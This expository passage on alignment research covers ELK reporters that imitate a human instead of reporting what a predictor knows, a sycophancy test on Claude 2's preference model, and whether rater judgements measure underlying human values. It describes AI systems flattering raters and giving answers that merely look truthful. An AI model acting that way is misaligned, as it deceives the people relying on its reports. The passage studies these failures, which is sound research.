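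A penalty on complexity or computing time could favour the translator, because it only has to read off a fact, while a simulator has to reproduce a person's whole reasoning about a video. But a powerful predictor might represent the world so differently from people that translation would be harder than simulation.

Another proposal is to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict. A simulator ignores whatever the person can't see, so its answers should vary less than a translator's. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, in which a reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose one of the possible worlds that would fit the video. Its answers would vary but would be no more truthful than a simulator's. Where simulating a person is much simpler than translating, this trick is also simpler than translating.

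These counterexamples show possible results of training, which may not be the usual ones. The center wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so one plausible failure was enough to reject a proposal. An ordinary reporter might still turn out to be a translator.

Sharma and colleagues tested the Claude 2 preference model with an added exchange at the start of the conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. With this addition, the model selected less sycophantic replies, so it could distinguish truth from flattery better than its ordinary scores suggested. It was still much worse than an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

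### Whether values are a pattern apart from the judgements

All of these arguments assume that raters can be wrong about human values. One view is that human values are a pattern separate from the ratings, which measure it imperfectly, as thermometer readings measure the melting point of lead. People treat their own choices this way. Someone who chose an answer and then learned it was false will usually say she made a mistake, not that her values have changed.

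On this view, the evidence for values comes from comparing many records, such as crowdworkers' choices, upvotes, complaints, apologies and laws. Each has its own quirks, but they might have something in common. A learner that compresses them all together could describe what they share once and each record's quirks separately. The shared part would then be a real pattern by Dennett's criterion, and it would be robust in Brading's sense because people could find it in different ways.

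The opposing view is that a record of judgements can always be divided into preferences and mistakes in another way. Suppose raters choose the worse answer 4% of the time. Someone else could claim that they never err and that they valued the "worse" answer in those cases. Both accounts predict the same choices, and the second is at least as short because it doesn't have to describe errors separately. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that simplicity can't determine how to make this division, and that someone has to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake. The argument resembles McAllister's point that any dataset is the sum of any pattern and a remainder.

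Recording a rater's later regrets helps, because anyone who assumes she never errs must then explain why she took her choice back. A sceptic can answer that regrets are judgements too, and that habits can also affect them. For example, people might regret a choice because of how the researcher described it to them.

The first view is much stronger for factual questions, because whether an answer contains a false claim doesn't depend on anyone's approval, and people can check it without asking raters what they like. A model that learns to please raters who can't check has missed a pattern that exists apart from their ratings. The second view is closer to the truth for matters of taste, such as lists and jokes, where the only standard is what people prefer when they know what they are choosing.

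Preferences on moral questions are harder to classify as artifacts. Chatbot Arena's voters tended to favour answers that endorsed invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavoured them. Neither dataset contains a standard for calling the Chatbot Arena voters wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to judge which claims were invalid, but that model had also learned from people's judgements.
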